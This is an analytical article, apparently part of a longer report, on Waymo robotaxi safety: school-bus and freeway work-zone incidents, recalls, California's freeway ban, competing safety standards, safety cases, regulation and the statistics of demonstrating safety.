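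On 20 November the district had asked Waymo to stop operating in its area for the few hours a day when children get on and off buses, until the cars could pass buses legally. Waymo refused. When CBS News asked about the federal investigation, the company cited its fivefold reduction in injury crashes. That figure is relevant to whether Waymo should operate in Austin at all, but it doesn't address the district's request for a limited pause.

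Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December by sending them new software, without taking them to a workshop. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to examine whether the new software was adequate. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026), the agency also wants to find out what caused the later incidents.

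Events involving freeway work zones followed a similar course. The table lists the November incident alongside the dates from Waymo's recall report, as given by Neowin (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Place | Entries into closed roads or lanes |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 |
| 5 November | Route 101 near Burlingame | 3 |

In Phoenix the cars drove past signs saying that the ramps were closed. In the Bay Area they drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. The June recall covered all 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system, and InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that some had travelled through the closed lanes at freeway speed. It was the fleet's sixth recall, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

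Waymo restricted freeway driving, worked on a remedy and later resumed the service. After the November incidents, California's DMV changed the company's permit to bar its driverless cars from freeways. A DMV spokesman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that these operations pose "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones. To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

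*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Seven cars entering the same kind of closure on one day are hard to see as isolated. On 19 November the company filed another recall over closed freeway lanes and was still working on a remedy. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a second recall filed that day. A Waymo had correctly followed an officer's directions at a junction, but something then blocked its view of the officer and it was involved in a collision. Waymo had already updated the cars by 6 November.

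Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the freeway closures covered by the November recall, but the statistics of rare deaths show that this is weak evidence of safety. Even if nobody was hurt in any of the 16 entries in the table, an injury risk as high as one in six per entry would still produce that result 5 percent of the time. The entries were also not independent, since several cars made the same mistake on the same day, perhaps at the same place. Sixteen cars passing one empty work site would provide hardly more evidence than one car doing so.

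Human drivers make different mistakes, but Waymo's cars share software, so if one misreads a road closure, every car in the fleet that meets a similar closure may do the same. The fleet's average safety record over past miles can therefore look excellent until the circumstances that trigger a fault become common, for example when school buses return for a new term or roadworks season begins.

Supporters of full automation answer that a correction also reaches every car. That is an advantage over retraining drivers one at a time, but only if the correction works. In both of these cases, incidents continued after Waymo thought it had dealt with the problem. Philip Koopman had already criticised this pattern at the time of the June recall. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he notes that the first entry on 11 April led to no apparent immediate action, and five more followed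 eight days later.

William Riggs, who had defended the Waymo in the Santa Monica collision, also supports the suspension. He says in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that driverless cars remain safer than people but often "can't understand context". The DMV's order fits the evidence well. Waymo's crash comparison covers surface streets, where its cars may still operate, but leaves out freeways because the cars have driven too few miles there. The strong record on surface streets was therefore no reason to expect the same on freeways.

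### Which driver should the car have to beat?

Regulators could allow a car to operate without a human driver once it crashes less often than the average driver. Waymo meets this standard for injury crashes on surface streets in its five cities. The standard is easy to understand and concerns actual harm. But the average includes people who should not be driving at all, and a company can only show that its cars meet the standard after they have driven millions of miles.

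Some want a stricter standard. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the NTSB, says in CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) that self-driving cars should "be held to a higher standard". Britain has written one into law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Before authorising a vehicle as self-driving, the authorities must also be satisfied that it can drive legally, which the Act defines as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence.

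Waymo would probably pass the British test on crash rates alone. Nobody knows how often careful and competent people crash, but judging by the interval for serious injuries, Waymo's true rate is probably no more than 15 percent of the average driver's. A careful driver would have to be about seven times safer than average to do better than that, which seems unlikely on the same streets.

It might still fail on conduct. A careful and competent driver does not pass a school bus while a child is crossing, or drive between cones into a lane where people are working. But a fleet drives far more than any person does, so 20 violations in one school term are much worse from one person than from hundreds of cars. A fair comparison would count how many school buses each fleet or driver met and how many of those they passed illegally. Many human drivers also pass school buses illegally, as five did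 in the Austin incident that the NTSB is investigating. Waymo could strengthen its position by publishing how many buses its cars stop for correctly.

This gap between crash rates and conduct is a reason to require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. For a freeway service, one claim might be that the car recognises closed lanes. The evidence could include tests with cones, signs, barriers and flares, by day and by night, and an explanation of why those tests represent the closures the car will encounter. An outsider can then look for missing claims or evidence before anyone gets hurt.

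Waymo uses this approach. It decides beforehand whether its cars are safe enough, through a safety case that is supposed to show an "absence of unreasonable risk", and then uses the crash record as a check. Waymo says its crash comparison is not meant to establish whether the cars are safe enough.

Waymo's freeway service shows the limits of a safety case. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that when the service launched in November 2025, Pierre Kreitmann, one of Waymo's engineering directors, pointed out that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Those two situations led California to ban the cars a year later. Waymo had identified the hazards, so the failure was in its evidence that the cars could handle them. A company that writes and judges its own safety case may not notice when that evidence is weak, which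 is an argument for independent review.

### What the law requires now

United Nations rules already use the phrase "competent and careful" for conditional automation on motorways. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a broader draft global regulation for automated driving. The draft combines a similar standard of driving with a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and reporting once the cars are in use. In countries that apply UN vehicle rules, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale.

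The United States relies more on action after vehicles are on the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, not how well software drives. NHTSA collects crash reports, investigates defects and can require a recall. This process can be slow. In the school-bus case, more than a year passed between the first federal investigation and the query into whether the remedy had worked, and the cars kept driving near schools throughout.

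California also has its own permit system. Under rules approved on 28 April 2026, a company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer a service (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Each phase requires 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles. Companies must also submit a safety case, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. In an earlier draft of the rules for heavy trucks, California DMV (2025) asked manufacturers to explain why their evidence showed no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury.

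Meeting the mileage requirement proves very little by itself. At the rate in Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would average about 0.19 injury crashes in 50,000 miles. A car five times as dangerous would average about 0.94, and would still have a 39 percent chance of completing the phase without an injury crash. Testing over this distance can expose a car that is clearly unready, but nearly all the evidence that a car is safe has to come from the safety case. The DMV's power to restrict a permit later also matters a great deal, because some faults will appear only in service.

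### Should imperfect cars go into service early?

If automated cars are safer than human drivers, each year of delay leads to deaths they would have prevented. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, also at RAND, modelled the effect of allowing the cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, compared with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. They varied how fast people would adopt the cars and how fast the cars would improve. Over several decades, allowing the cars early almost always saved more lives, in some cases more than half a million in the United States, and waiting was never clearly better.

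Waymo cites this study in its answer to people who would rather wait until the technology is perfect. It argues that the cars save some lives straight away and improve faster because they gain experience on the road.

The main difficulty is that the model assumes the cars are known to be 10 percent safer, which is hard to establish because deaths are rare. Even if a fleet's death rate really were 10 percent lower than that of human drivers, the fleet would have to drive about 20 billion miles, some 75 times Waymo's total, to have even odds of demonstrating this with 95 percent confidence. A regulator could easily approve a car believing it to be 10 percent safer than human drivers when it is 10 percent more dangerous.

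How much this matters depends on the size of the fleet. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. If automated cars drove a tenth of that, a death rate 10 percent above or below that of human drivers would mean about 380 more or fewer deaths a year. But a fleet that large would cover 20 billion miles in less than a month, so regulators would soon know whether it was safer. A fleet of a few thousand cars provides much less evidence about deaths, but it also does much less harm if the regulator is wrong. This favours expanding in stages, with permission for each stage depending on the results of the last.

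The model also assumes that experience leads to improvement. It often does, and Waymo's crash rate has fallen. But improvement is not automatic, since incidents with school buses continued after Waymo introduced a fix based on earlier ones.

Public trust might not survive a serious failure either. Baron reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, thinks society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies are open about safety. Cruise is a less encouraging example. General Motors closed the company 14 months after the San Francisco crash, and in that time regulators found that Cruise had not been open with them about the crash. If a bad early deployment sets the technology back by years, it could lead to more deaths even on Kalra and Groves's reasoning.

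Koopman and the law professor William Widen objected in 2024 that a lower total number of deaths does not make a car acceptably safe if it drives negligently or shifts risk onto vulnerable people. Suppose automated cars halved deaths among people in cars but doubled them among pedestrians. The total might fall, but pedestrians would be in more danger while others benefited. Waymo's record shows no sign of this for pedestrians overall, whose injury crashes fell even more than the average. The objection applies more strongly to road workers and to children at school buses, who are exposed to particular mistakes that Waymo's cars have repeated.

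Waymo no longer has much need of the argument for early deployment on the streets of its five cities, because its cars there have passed the 75 percent improvement in injury crashes that Kalra and Groves treated as a reason to wait. The argument now concerns new companies and new conditions. Waymo did learn from an early launch on freeways that its cars could not reliably recognise a closed lane, but it might have learned the same thing, with less risk to road workers, from tests with a specialist behind the wheel.
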